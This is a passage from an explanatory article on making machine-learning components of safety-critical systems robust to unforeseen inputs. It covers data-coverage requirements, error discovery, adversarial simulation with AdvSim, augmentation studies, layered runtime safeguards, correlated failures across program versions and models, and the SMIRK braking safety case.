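Aviation has some of the most detailed requirements. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published guidance on machine learning in 2024. EASA expects test data to cover the whole operational domain with "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). Data are complete if they include every relevant condition, and representative if conditions appear in the data about as often as they will in service.

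These aims can conflict. If one vehicle in 100,000 is a one-wheeled board, a representative set of 100,000 vehicles contains about one, too few to learn from. The National Academies committee wants engineers to collect extra training data for such cases, but to use data that match real conditions when they adjust the system's confidence levels.

EASA doesn't specify how complete the data must be. In an earlier project with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, it proposed dividing the domain into cells and checking that each holds enough examples. Stefani and colleagues note that the project's case study judged this by eye. They propose a stricter rule, that every relevant cell must contain at least one test, and try it on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft.

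Five variables describe each encounter, including the height difference and the time until the aircraft are closest. Dividing each variable into small steps gives 55,296,000 combinations. Stefani and colleagues leave out the system's previous instruction and treat the other aircraft's climb rate as fixed, which reduces the number to 192,000. They then remove encounters that can't end in a near collision, which means coming within 100 feet. An aircraft that climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute covers at most 533 feet in ten seconds, so with ten seconds left, only aircraft within 633 feet of each other in height can nearly collide. They also remove encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart, which leaves 76,416 combinations.

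Existing simulations, with 1.97 million rows of data, covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.6%. The low figure is unsurprising because nobody had designed the simulations for coverage. The method also lists the missing combinations for engineers to simulate next.

Stefani and colleagues write that the reduction keeps every combination relevant to safety. This is true only if the other aircraft flies level, as it does in all the encounters they considered. Even full coverage would include no encounter with a climbing or descending aircraft, much as the list of ten factors included no sideways cars. They acknowledge that a test in every cell doesn't prove correct behaviour in any cell, and that the network may represent very different inputs in nearly the same way.

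The EU's AI Act requires data for high-risk systems to be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete for their purpose. In response, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in 2025. It planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The industry's own standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324, is still a draft. *WG 114*, the web page of the EUROCAE group writing it, lists a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

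*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reviews public driving datasets from the perspective of ISO/PAS 8800, the standard for AI in road vehicles. It finds that the Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection of real recordings, explicitly addresses properties such as correctness and traceability, but completeness and representativeness only partly or implicitly. A car maker that trains on such a dataset therefore has to work out for itself which conditions are missing.

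## Collecting and generating data for the gaps

When engineers know which conditions their data lack, they can record those conditions or create them artificially. The National Academies committee calls the idea of collecting novel inputs for a novelty detector paradoxical, because training on them makes them familiar. Suppose a car's engineers obtain 500 photographs of one-wheeled boards. If they train the classifier on all of them, they have none left for testing the detector, but if they save them all for the test, the car goes into service unable to recognise the boards.

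They could test the detector first and train on the boards afterwards. But retraining changes the representation, so the test result would describe a detector the car no longer uses. Or they could train a second network without the boards, use it only for the test, and assume that the detector in the car behaves similarly.

A detector that checks whether the car has left its operational domain doesn't have this problem. If engineers designed a car for dry weather, snow remains outside its domain however many pictures of snow they collect. The committee therefore suggests that engineers "surround" the domain with examples of all the ways to leave it, and train a classifier to find the boundary. More data also help the car's ordinary classifier and planner, if engineers can work out which data to collect.

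### Paying people to find errors

According to Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, Attenberg and colleagues paid people to find web pages that a hate-speech filter had confidently misjudged. They found that many confident errors are systematic and lie close together in the feature space, forming blind spots. Finding one error can therefore lead to many more. People can also use knowledge that the training data lack, such as a slang term that came into use last month.

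Searching from scratch takes people a lot of time, so Lakkaraju and colleagues have an algorithm choose the inputs, and a person only supplies the correct labels. The algorithm needs a large set of unlabelled inputs, the model's answer and confidence for each, and a limit on the number of labels it may request. It works without access to the model's training data or internals.

In their main test, they trained a model on black dogs and on cats of other colours, then searched a second set of photographs for dogs that the model had labelled as cats with more than 65% confidence. The algorithm first sorts the photographs into groups with similar features and similar confidence. It then repeatedly picks a group, draws a random photograph from it and asks a person what the animal is. To pick the group, it calculates a priority for each one, which in simplified form is

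$$\bar{u}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_i}}$$

Here $\bar{u}_i$ is the average reward from group $i$, $n_i$ is the number of photographs checked in that group, and $n$ is the total number checked. The reward for finding an error is 1, minus a small penalty for the person's time. Suppose that after 20 checks, ten checks in one group have found eight errors and two checks in another have found one. Ignoring the penalty, the groups' priorities are 0.8 + 0.77 = 1.57 and 0.5 + 1.73 = 2.23. The algorithm tries the second group next because so few of its photographs have been checked. The full version also gives less weight to old results from a group as its photographs run out.

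The algorithm often returned to groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and seldom to a group of white cats, which the model had seen in training. It did better than checking random photographs, those with the lowest confidence, or those least like the training data, even though the last method had access to the training data. The rule for picking groups beat all the alternatives on three of the study's four collections. On the fourth, where a model trained on reviews of electronics judged reviews of books, an existing rule did slightly better.

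Lakkaraju and colleagues say their method can succeed only if the errors cluster and the available features can describe the clusters. If the cancer patients at the health centre have records just like those of its asthma patients, no grouping can separate them. The set of inputs must also contain the errors, so a search of last year's street images won't find a vehicle that went on sale this year.

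Bansal and Weld object that this method gives the hundredth white chihuahua the same reward as the first example of a new kind of error. They instead reward a set of discovered errors for how well it covers the inputs in the search:

$$U = \sum_x c_x \max_{q}\, \text{sim}(x, q)$$

The sum runs over all the inputs, $c_x$ is the model's confidence in its answer for input $x$, and $\text{sim}(x, q)$ is the similarity between $x$ and a discovered error $q$. Suppose one blind spot contains four photographs and another contains two, all with a confidence close to 1. Two different photographs have a similarity of 0.8 if they are in the same blind spot and 0 otherwise. The first error from the larger blind spot is worth 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4. A second error from that blind spot adds only 0.2, while one from the smaller blind spot adds 1.8.

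On four collections, their method scored between 24% and 46% higher than the earlier one, and on average reached about 61% of the score of a search given the location of every error. The comparison favours their method because it uses their own measure of success, which the earlier algorithm wasn't designed for. But the examples support their objection. In one test, the model's training data included no black cats, and the model tended to mistake cats for dogs. Most of the first five errors found by the earlier method were tabby cats near a cage, while the new method found a more varied set. The tabby errors were still useful to find, because the researchers had removed only black cats and hadn't planned this weakness.

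Engineers deciding what data to collect next would probably prefer the varied set. If they already know that the model mislabels white dogs and want more examples for retraining, the older method may suit them better.

### Searching with a simulator

A simulator lets engineers test cases that nobody has recorded, and Dietterich describes a way to choose those cases. Engineers train the component on an initial set of real data, build a simulation of the system and check it against reality. They then fit a surrogate model, an approximation that takes less computation than the simulation and predicts how a simulated case will turn out and how uncertain that prediction is. They use the surrogate to help choose the next batch of cases, simulate those cases, retrain the component and update the surrogate. They repeat these steps until the data cover the dangerous situations well.

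To choose a case to simulate, engineers can add a multiple of the uncertainty to the predicted danger score. Suppose a cut-in from close range has a score of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.5, while a cut-in on a curve has a score of 3 and an uncertainty of 2. With a multiplier of 3, the totals are 6.5 and 9, so the engineers simulate the cut-in on the curve first.

Dietterich illustrates the search for dangerous cases with AdvSim, a method that changes the behaviour of other vehicles until an automated car makes a dangerous plan. In *AdvSim*, Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021) started with 5,000 recordings of driving in North American cities. They took from each the six seconds in which a different choice by the automated car would most often have led to a collision, and discarded recordings with too little interaction between vehicles, which left 409 test scenes.

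In each scene, the main version of the method changes the path of one nearby vehicle. It can alter the vehicle's acceleration and steering, and move its starting point by up to five metres. The new path must stay on the road and avoid all other road users, as well as the path that the automated car's human driver originally took. The planner could therefore always avoid a collision by following the human driver's path.

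AdvSim must then change the recording from the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. It removes the vehicle's points from the recording, fills the hole with simulated background, inserts the vehicle in its new place and deletes the points that the vehicle would now hide. The planning system receives one second of this recording and plans the next five seconds. The method scores the plan for collisions and for departures from the human driver's path, and some versions also score discomfort and broken traffic rules. A surrogate model uses the score to suggest the next change.

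Wang and colleagues tested four planning systems. For one of them, called P3, they also measured whether extra training helped. The table gives the share of scenes in which its plan led to a collision within five seconds:

| Training | Original scenes | Altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.5% | 32.0% |
| Standard, then difficult real scenes | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| Standard, then scenes altered by AdvSim | 7.3% | 17.7% |

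Dietterich calls the rise from 8.5% to 32.0% a 376% increase, but 32.0 is 3.76 times 8.5, so the increase is 276%. Training on altered scenes then reduced the collision rate by 14.3 percentage points. Training on difficult real scenes reduced it by 10.9 points without any artificial data, so a team that already has many recordings should probably search them for difficult scenes first.

Retraining helped P3 less on scenes that AdvSim had altered to defeat the other three systems. It lowered P3's collision rate by between 17% and 22% on those scenes, compared with 45% on scenes altered to defeat P3 itself. The researchers seem to have tested the retrained P3 on scenes that AdvSim had found by attacking the original version. A new search against the retrained version might uncover other weaknesses, and Dietterich leaves open how much repeating the process would help.

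These collision rates are far higher than they would be on an ordinary drive, because the researchers chose difficult scenes and then made them harder. The other vehicles also followed fixed paths and the planner couldn't revise its plan, whereas on a real road either driver might brake in time.

Using a surrogate saved a lot of computation. In a comparison of search methods, the search with a surrogate found changes that raised P3's collision rate to 28.5% in 75 attempts per scene. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best attempts, reached 23.3% in 1,600 attempts, and a random search reached 14.7% in 100.

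### Checking between the training examples

AdvSim looks for dangerous outcomes. Dietterich also proposes looking for places where the network behaves strangely between two training examples, even if no accident follows. This tests the assumption from the previous section that a network handles cases between its examples sensibly. For neighbouring examples $x_1$ and $x_2$ and a network $f$, engineers look for the mixture with the largest difference

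$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \left| f\big(\alpha x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_2\big) - \big(\alpha f(x_1) + (1-\alpha) f(x_2)\big) \right|$$

The first term is the network's answer for a mixture of the two inputs, and the second is the same mixture of its answers for each input. Suppose a network estimates the gap that a lorry needs. It correctly gives 30 metres at a speed of 20 metres per second and 38 metres at 24. At 22 metres per second, a straight line between these answers gives 34 metres, but the network gives 21 metres. The engineers work out the correct gap at that speed, add it to the training data, retrain the network and search again until they find no more large differences.

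A large difference isn't always an error. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the correct gap follows a slight curve. If the difference comes from that curve, the engineers have taken one measurement only to confirm that the network was right, which wastes little effort unless it happens often.

Engineers can't just average the pixels of two street photographs, because the result shows two faint, overlapping streets. Dietterich therefore wants to mix descriptions of scenarios, such as the speeds and positions of the vehicles, and simulate an image for each mixture. With several parameters, engineers would compare each case with roughly as many of its nearest neighbours as there are parameters. Mathematical methods for finding the largest difference exist, but Dietterich warns that they may not work for large networks.

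### Altering existing data

Data augmentation is a much cheaper way to fill gaps. Engineers randomly change the training images, for example by rotating them, shifting their colours or adding noise, and keep the original labels. If all their pictures of lorries are sharp, adding blurred copies makes the data vary in sharpness, and the network learns to recognise blurred lorries as lorries.

Augmentation can also separate features that happen to occur together. The National Academies committee describes a network that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. Engineers can detect such a shortcut by replacing the backgrounds of test images and discourage it by doing the same to the training images.

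However, the usual kind of augmentation can be counterproductive for a novelty detector. If engineers add random sideways speeds to the training data of the small network that tells cars from lorries, and keep the labels, the network learns to ignore sideways speed. A detector that uses its representation still can't detect unusual sideways speeds. The engineers can avoid this by also training the network to predict sideways speed, so that it needs a feature for it.

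Even for classification, early experiments found that the benefit of augmentation could be very narrow. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks to sort distorted images into 16 categories. The distortions included uniform noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. A network trained on uniform noise recognised objects in it better than people did. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did little better than guessing on uniform noise, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

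Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on all the distortions except one of these two kinds of noise. Accuracy on the missing kind was 11% to 14%, compared with about 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that kind. They concluded that augmentation alone may not be enough, since nobody can train on every possible distortion.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that the benefit depends on how similar the training changes are to the test distortions. To measure similarity, they recorded how each change shifted the representation of a set of images, on average, in an ordinary network. They then calculated the distance from a test distortion $c$ to the closest of the training changes $a$:

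$$d = \min_{a}\, \lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \rVert$$

Here $f$ is the average shift in the representation. They trained networks with 512 combinations of nine simple changes. For 12 of the 15 test distortions, a smaller distance went with fewer errors (rank correlation above 0.6). For example, an image made by overlaying shifted copies of a picture resembles one with motion blur. Networks trained on such images made fewer errors on motion-blurred pictures, even though their training data contained none.

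This raised the suspicion that augmentation methods did well on the standard benchmark, ImageNet-C, because its distortions resembled the training changes. Mintun and colleagues therefore chose ten new distortions that were as hard for an ordinary network but as different as possible from the old ones. The table gives error rates:

| Training changes | ImageNet-C | New distortions |
|---|---|---|
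| Standard only | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix (mixtures of simple changes) | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment (changes made inside another network) with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian lowers the error rate by 8.8 percentage points on the old distortions but by only 1.1 on the new ones. The two methods with more varied changes keep more than half of their benefit on the new distortions. A model also seems to need few examples of each distortion. In another experiment, the training images contained a mixture of motion blur and a noise that changes scattered pixels, and errors on the noise stayed low until hardly any of the images contained it. Engineers who don't know what distortions to expect can therefore try many different kinds, with a few examples of each.

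Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that images from the web already include blur, noise, snow and compression, so good results on ImageNet-C no longer show that a network trained on such images can handle something new. They designed six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines.

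A large network trained on web images, but not on these distortions, classified 25% to 88% of the images correctly, depending on the distortion. With 16 categories, guessing would again give about 6%. On most of the distortions, the best of the dozens of models in the study matched or beat the best of 19 people, though people did better on the strongest version of the vertical lines. Broad training seems to transfer to new distortions far better than the narrow training of 2018 did, but the two studies used different distortions, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

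After further training on the six distortions themselves, the same network scored between 67% and 98%. The researchers did this only to check that the images still contained enough information to recognise the objects, and the result does not show how the network would perform on other distortions.

All these tests use familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions. The results are encouraging for problems like mud on a car's lens, but the tests don't cover whether the car can handle a new kind of vehicle.

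### Simulated and generated events

Some events, such as a child running in front of a lorry, are too rare or too dangerous to record on purpose. The National Academies committee suggests simulations and special test tracks for these. To train a controller for a machine, people can first operate the machine by hand to produce good examples. Early versions of the controller can then operate it to add variety to the data.

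Simulated data differ from real data in ways that affect the network, a problem the committee calls sim-to-real shift. For instance, a simulated wet road may reflect headlights too evenly, and a network trained on it may mistake real reflections for oncoming cars. AdvSim reduces this risk by simulating only the altered parts of each scene and leaving the rest of the lidar recording unchanged.

Engineers can also use generative models, such as image generators trained on real pictures. The committee mentions them only briefly as a source of training data. A generative world model also predicts how a scene will continue, for example if the car brakes. Generative models are most obviously useful for filling in missing combinations. A generator that has learned what horses and fog look like can produce a horse in fog, even if no camera on the road has recorded one.

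However, engineers would normally have to request the horse specifically. If a generator reproduces the frequencies in its training data, combinations that are rare in that data will also be rare in the scenes it generates at random.

A generated event can also look realistic but unfold incorrectly. If asked for a car that moves sideways, a video generator might produce one that skids as if on ice, because most of the sideways-moving cars in its training videos were skidding. A car with wheels that turn 90 degrees can stop halfway into the lane, but a planner trained on the generated videos would learn to expect it to keep sliding.

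Engineers can test whether generated events help on real roads by training one version of a system with them and one without, then comparing the two on real recordings of the same kinds of events. The recordings must not have been part of the generator's training data, or the test will be too easy. Engineers most need generated data for the rarest events, but there may be only a handful of recordings of these, so the comparison will be least informative for them.

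### What the search leaves fixed

AdvSim can never produce the car moving sideways, however long it searches. It describes each vehicle by its position, the direction it faces, its forward speed and the curve of its path, and every vehicle moves in the direction it faces. Searching between training examples has the same limit, because any mixture of vehicles with no sideways speed also has none.

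A generator trained on broad video is less limited. Like a foundation model, it may have learned sideways motion from other objects, and could by chance apply that motion to a car. But it probably won't do so often unless someone prompts it to, and it can't add anything its training data never recorded, such as ultraviolet reflections.

People who search for errors can use knowledge that isn't in the data. For example, a mechanic who has seen a prototype car whose wheels turn so that it can move sideways might suggest testing for one. The engineers could then add a sideways speed to AdvSim's vehicle model, which should be a small software change, and search for manoeuvres that the planner handles badly. If nobody involved has heard of such a car, the sideways speed stays at 0 in every scene they record or simulate.

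## Layers of defence while the system runs

An automated car will eventually meet something its engineers did not anticipate, however carefully they searched their data for gaps. They therefore build in several safeguards that operate while the car drives, so that one may work when another fails. Safeguards that need little information about an object are the most likely to work on an unforeseen one.

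Suppose an automated car is driving at 36 km/h past a row of parked cars. One of them is the car from the earlier examples that can move sideways, a type nobody on the design team has heard of. As the automated car approaches, the parked car moves sideways into the road.

### Sensors and novelty detectors

The automated car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, which works like a lidar but uses radio waves. An object only has to give off or reflect the right kind of light or radio waves to show up on these sensors. Combining them helps because they have different weaknesses. Darkness hampers the camera but not the lidar, which supplies its own light, and fog hampers both far more than it hampers the radar. The radar measures speed directly, but only towards or away from the sensor, so it measures almost no speed for a car sliding across the road straight ahead. The lidar detects the movement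 from the change in that car's position between scans.

Each learned component then has its own novelty detector. A typical design shown by the National Academies committee has eight separate vision components, and other learned parts may combine their results or plan a path. Separate detectors are useful because an input can be ordinary for one component and novel for another. For example, when a car moves sideways at an unusual speed, the image classifier correctly labels it a car, so its detector probably raises no alarm. But if the system calculates the sideways speed, a range check on the input to the path-prediction component does raise one.

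More detectors also mean more false alarms. If eight detectors each raise a false alarm on 5% of ordinary inputs, independently, then at least one of them raises a false alarm on 34% of ordinary inputs (1 − 0.95⁸). To keep the combined false alarm rate at 5%, engineers would have to limit each detector's rate to about 0.6%, and each would then miss more novel inputs.

### Leaving the operational domain

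An operational-domain detector checks the surroundings and needs no information about the object. The committee describes one for a system that may drive only on motorways, by day and in good weather. It uses satellite positioning to identify the road, and cameras to measure the light and look for fog or rain. In the example of the sliding car, the street is dry and sunny, so this detector would not raise an alarm. It would help if the unfamiliar object appeared only in conditions outside the domain, such as a snowmobile on a snow-covered road.

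After training the detector on examples from just outside the domain, such as dusk, drizzle and motorway exits, engineers have to choose a threshold that catches nearly every departure without too many false alarms. Suppose the domain ends where visibility falls to 100 metres, and the detector's estimates of visibility have a standard deviation of 20 metres. If the detector raises an alarm whenever its estimate is below 140 metres, it catches about 98% of cases at the limit. But it also raises an alarm 69% of the time when the true visibility is 130 metres and the car could safely continue.

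The committee wants independent teams to specify and collect the test data for this detector, because one team may overlook a way of leaving the domain.

### A rule that does not depend on recognition

A safety envelope is a simple rule that limits what the planner may do, whatever the learned components output. For example, the rule might require the car to leave enough room around any solid object for the object to move. Applying this rule requires the object's position and an upper limit on its acceleration, but doesn't require identifying the object.

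Let $g$ be the sideways gap between the automated car and the parked one, and $a$ the greatest sideways acceleration that the rule allows for. The parked car then needs at least $\sqrt{2g/a}$ seconds to close the gap. If the automated car responds after $t$ seconds and brakes at a rate $b$, it can always either stop in time or get past first, provided its speed is at most

$$v = 2b\left(\sqrt{\frac{2g}{a}} - t\right)$$

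This leaves out the lengths of the two vehicles. With a gap of 1 metre, a sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, braking at 5 metres per second squared and a response time of half a second, the limit is 5 metres per second, or 18 km/h. The automated car in the example is driving twice as fast, so it must slow down or widen the gap to 2.25 metres.

The rule works even if every learned component mistakes the sliding car for an ordinary one. However, an engineer has to choose $a$, and one who believes that parked cars can only move forwards or backwards might set $a$ to 0 for them. The formula would then allow any speed, and the rule would depend on the classifier's label "parked car". To protect against unknown vehicles, the engineer has to allow for some sideways movement by every solid object.

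Many city streets don't have room for a gap of 2.25 metres, so the car would have to drive slowly past every row of parked cars because one of them might slide out. The lidar may also register a plastic bag or a cloud of steam as solid, and the car would brake for it.

### Caution and the fallback

The planner can adjust its behaviour to how uncertain the learned components are. If they can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the committee suggests that the car slow down and move closer, which may allow the vision system to recognise it. At night the car could also turn up its headlights. If the object is novel and appears able to move, the car should give it a very large margin.

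This layer needs accurate confidence figures. If a component predicts with 99% confidence that a pedestrian will go to one of three places, it should be right in 99% of such cases. If the classifier splits its probability between pedestrian and cyclist for the rider on the one-wheeled board, the planner can allow for a cyclist's speed. But if the path predictor gives full confidence to the parked car staying parked, and no detector raises an alarm, the planner gets no signal that extra caution is needed. This layer therefore misses many of the same cases as the layers before it.

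The last layer is the fallback, which needs no information about the object but does need something to trigger it and a safer state for the system to move to. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a Swedish railway system that runs two separately written programs and turns the signals red if their results differ. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement between two programs disconnects the system that controls the wing slats and flaps, and backup procedures allow the aircraft to land safely.

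A car has no equally safe state. Stopping at the roadside is usually reasonable, but stopping in a motorway lane may cause a collision from behind. The car also can't stop for every alarm if its detector raises a false one every two seconds, as in the earlier example of rare novelties. Engineers can instead make the car slow slightly for a weak alarm and stop only for a strong or persistent one.

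### How misses combine

Suppose three layers each miss 1 unfamiliar object in 100, and any one of them can make the car slow down. If they fail independently, all three miss the same object with a probability of

$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.000001$$

or 1 in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses have a cause that defeats all three. One dirty camera, for example, might supply the classifier, its novelty detector and the fog detector. The joint miss rate is then

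$$0.1 \times 0.01 + (\text{less than } 0.000001) \approx 0.001$$

or about 1 in 1,000. A fourth layer that uses the same camera hardly changes this figure, and neither does making the three layers much better at everything else. The engineers have to remove the shared cause, for instance by giving one of the layers a different sensor.

If an input differs from familiar ones only in a way that none of the layers measures, none of them will detect it, however many there are. One example is the slippery asphalt coating that looks different only in ultraviolet light. It isn't an obstacle, and light rain may be within the operational domain. If the coating halves the braking rate, the car needs 20 metres instead of 10 to stop from 36 km/h. The safety envelope's formula assumes normal grip, so it sets the speed limit too high.

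The arithmetic also depends on how engineers connect the layers. Suppose two detectors each miss 60% of novel frames and raise false alarms on 5% of ordinary ones, independently of each other:

| The car responds if | Novel frames caught | False alarms on ordinary frames |
|---|---|---|
| either detector raises an alarm | 64% | 9.75% |
| both detectors raise an alarm | 16% | 0.25% |

A second detector thus reduces either misses or false alarms, but neither arrangement reduces both.

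### Evidence that failures coincide

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence on ordinary software. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing it with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers then ran all of them on one million random test cases.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 test cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed on the same two test cases. Four of the programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer has limited precision. Others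 had overlooked one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line.

Some advocates of using several program versions criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, and their results support the original finding. They gave the same specification to AI coding agents that used 23 different models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the entrance test. On a million test cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

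Trained models may share even more of their mistakes, because they often learn from similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two language models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

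A majority vote doesn't help much in such cases. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation for two models. If their error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, both are wrong with probability

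$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% are both wrong on 0.5% of inputs if their errors are independent, and on up to 5% if the weaker model also fails wherever the better one does. For two layers that each miss 1 in 100 cases, a correlation of just 0.1 between their misses raises the joint miss rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000.

Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether it helps to pair models from different families, such as those of two developers. Using 15 models, they measured how often both models in a pair would accept the same false claim. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, the average correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.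 A car maker that buys a second vision network from another supplier therefore can't assume that the two networks will fail on different objects.

These experiments concern language models, and the correlations may differ in a car's vision system. But *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) describes a limit that applies to any group of detectors. Suppose an image shows a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors both find the person, one of them finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. A voting rule can keep or drop the bicycle, so the combined system finds one or two of the three objects, but no voting rule can recover the dog.

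### SMIRK, a documented example

Car makers seldom publish their safety cases, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete one for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. SMIRK brakes for a lone pedestrian on straight country roads with no other traffic, in clear daylight, at speeds of up to 70 km/h.

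SMIRK works in steps:

1. The radar finds an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds.
2. A neural network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian there.
3. A novelty detector compresses and rebuilds that part of the image, and rejects the object if the copy is too poor.
4. A set of rules rejects impossible cases, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
5. If the object has passed all these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

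An unfamiliar object therefore makes SMIRK less likely to brake. Borg and colleagues chose this arrangement because SMIRK assists a human driver, who can still brake if it misses a pedestrian. The driver cannot prevent SMIRK from braking for nothing, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking, and the result can be fatal. An earlier paper on the system, *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), identifies the danger as rear-end collisions.

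The training images showed two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and cylinders as examples of other objects. For the final test, a separate team used a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, cubes and pyramids. The requirements allow at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres. Without the novelty detector, the system produced 330 false detections in 158,066 images, about twice the limit. With it, the system produced 23, none from a cube or a pyramid.

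But the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres rose from 210 to 2,972. The counts for each person, which include greater distances, show who they were:

| Pedestrian | Missed without novelty detector | Missed with novelty detector |
|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

Most of the misses involving the child occurred more than 80 metres away, where the requirements don't apply. The additional misses all occurred within 50 metres, where the driver has less time to react. Nearly all of them were images of the construction worker, probably because nobody in the training images wore work clothes.

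SMIRK still met its limit for missed pedestrians within 50 metres, missing 3.2% when 7% was allowed. It is less clear whether it met the requirement for sequences of five images. SMIRK missed a pedestrian more than once in 2.3% of sequences. The written requirement allows 1%, but Borg and colleagues' results table lists this as a pass against a limit of 3%.

The complete system did better than one might expect from the image counts. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, including four with the construction worker, SMIRK always braked at the first opportunity. It avoided a collision in 23 of them, and in the other two the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. It never braked for the simple shapes. However, once the detector has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps treating it as unfamiliar, so a single false alarm could prevent it from braking for a real person.

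Borg and colleagues switched off the novelty detector for objects closer than 10 metres because it couldn't reliably tell cylinders from people at that range. They attribute this to a shortage of close-up training images. The detector, which was meant to flag unfamiliar inputs, was therefore unreliable on inputs that were rare in its training data.

What happened to the construction worker might also happen to a rider on a one-wheeled board. The neural network could well recognise a person, but the unfamiliar board could then cause the novelty detector to prevent the car from braking. In a driverless car, engineers would need to reverse this response so that the car slows down for an unfamiliar object in its path. They would then have to accept more ghost braking or find another way to prevent it.

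### Criticism of stacked barriers

Safety engineers often picture layers of defence as slices of Swiss cheese. Each hole is a weakness, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) object that this model treats failures as random. They argue that risk depends on how a system's parts and the people around it interact, so multiplying the parts' failure rates gives "a false sense of control".

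A company's decisions can also weaken several layers at once. If passengers complain about needless stops and a manager orders engineers to raise all the alarm thresholds, the novelty detectors, the operational-domain detector and the fallback all become less sensitive. Calculations that assume the layers fail independently and at random do not include this possibility.

The calculation assumes independence, which is hard to test. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify this assumption when the required reliability is extremely high. To check a joint miss rate of 1 in a million directly, the car's engineers would need several million unfamiliar objects.

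Defenders of layers can reply that extra layers still help even when their failure probabilities can't simply be multiplied. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from their 48 programs and let the majority decide. The average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. Voting therefore helped, but far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently, which would have brought the average below 1. Knight and Leveson likewise wrote that their result did not mean that nobody should use several versions.

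They also pointed out that hardware designers look for causes that could disable several components and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make components fail differently. The car's engineers can do the same by listing the sensors, training data and assumptions that each layer uses. If the classifier, the path predictor and the safety envelope all assume that vehicles move in the direction they face, the engineers can see from the list that the layers share a weakness, provided somebody thinks to write that assumption down.

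Kroll and colleagues prefer removing a hazard to adding another barrier against it. On a street with parked cars on both sides, a low speed limit protects against a sliding car, a child who runs out and a door that opens suddenly, and it doesn't depend on detecting any of them in advance. The slower car arrives later but makes fewer emergency stops.

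## Finding and repairing new failures after deployment

Even if an automated car brakes in time when an unfamiliar parked car slides sideways into the road, every other car in the fleet still has the same gap in its training. The National Academies committee therefore requires systems that work in an open world to have an "outer loop", a process for finding novelties after deployment and extending the system to handle them. This loop is also the first real test of the novelty detector, because nobody can check beforehand whether the detector's training data vary in every way that matters.

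### The steps of the loop

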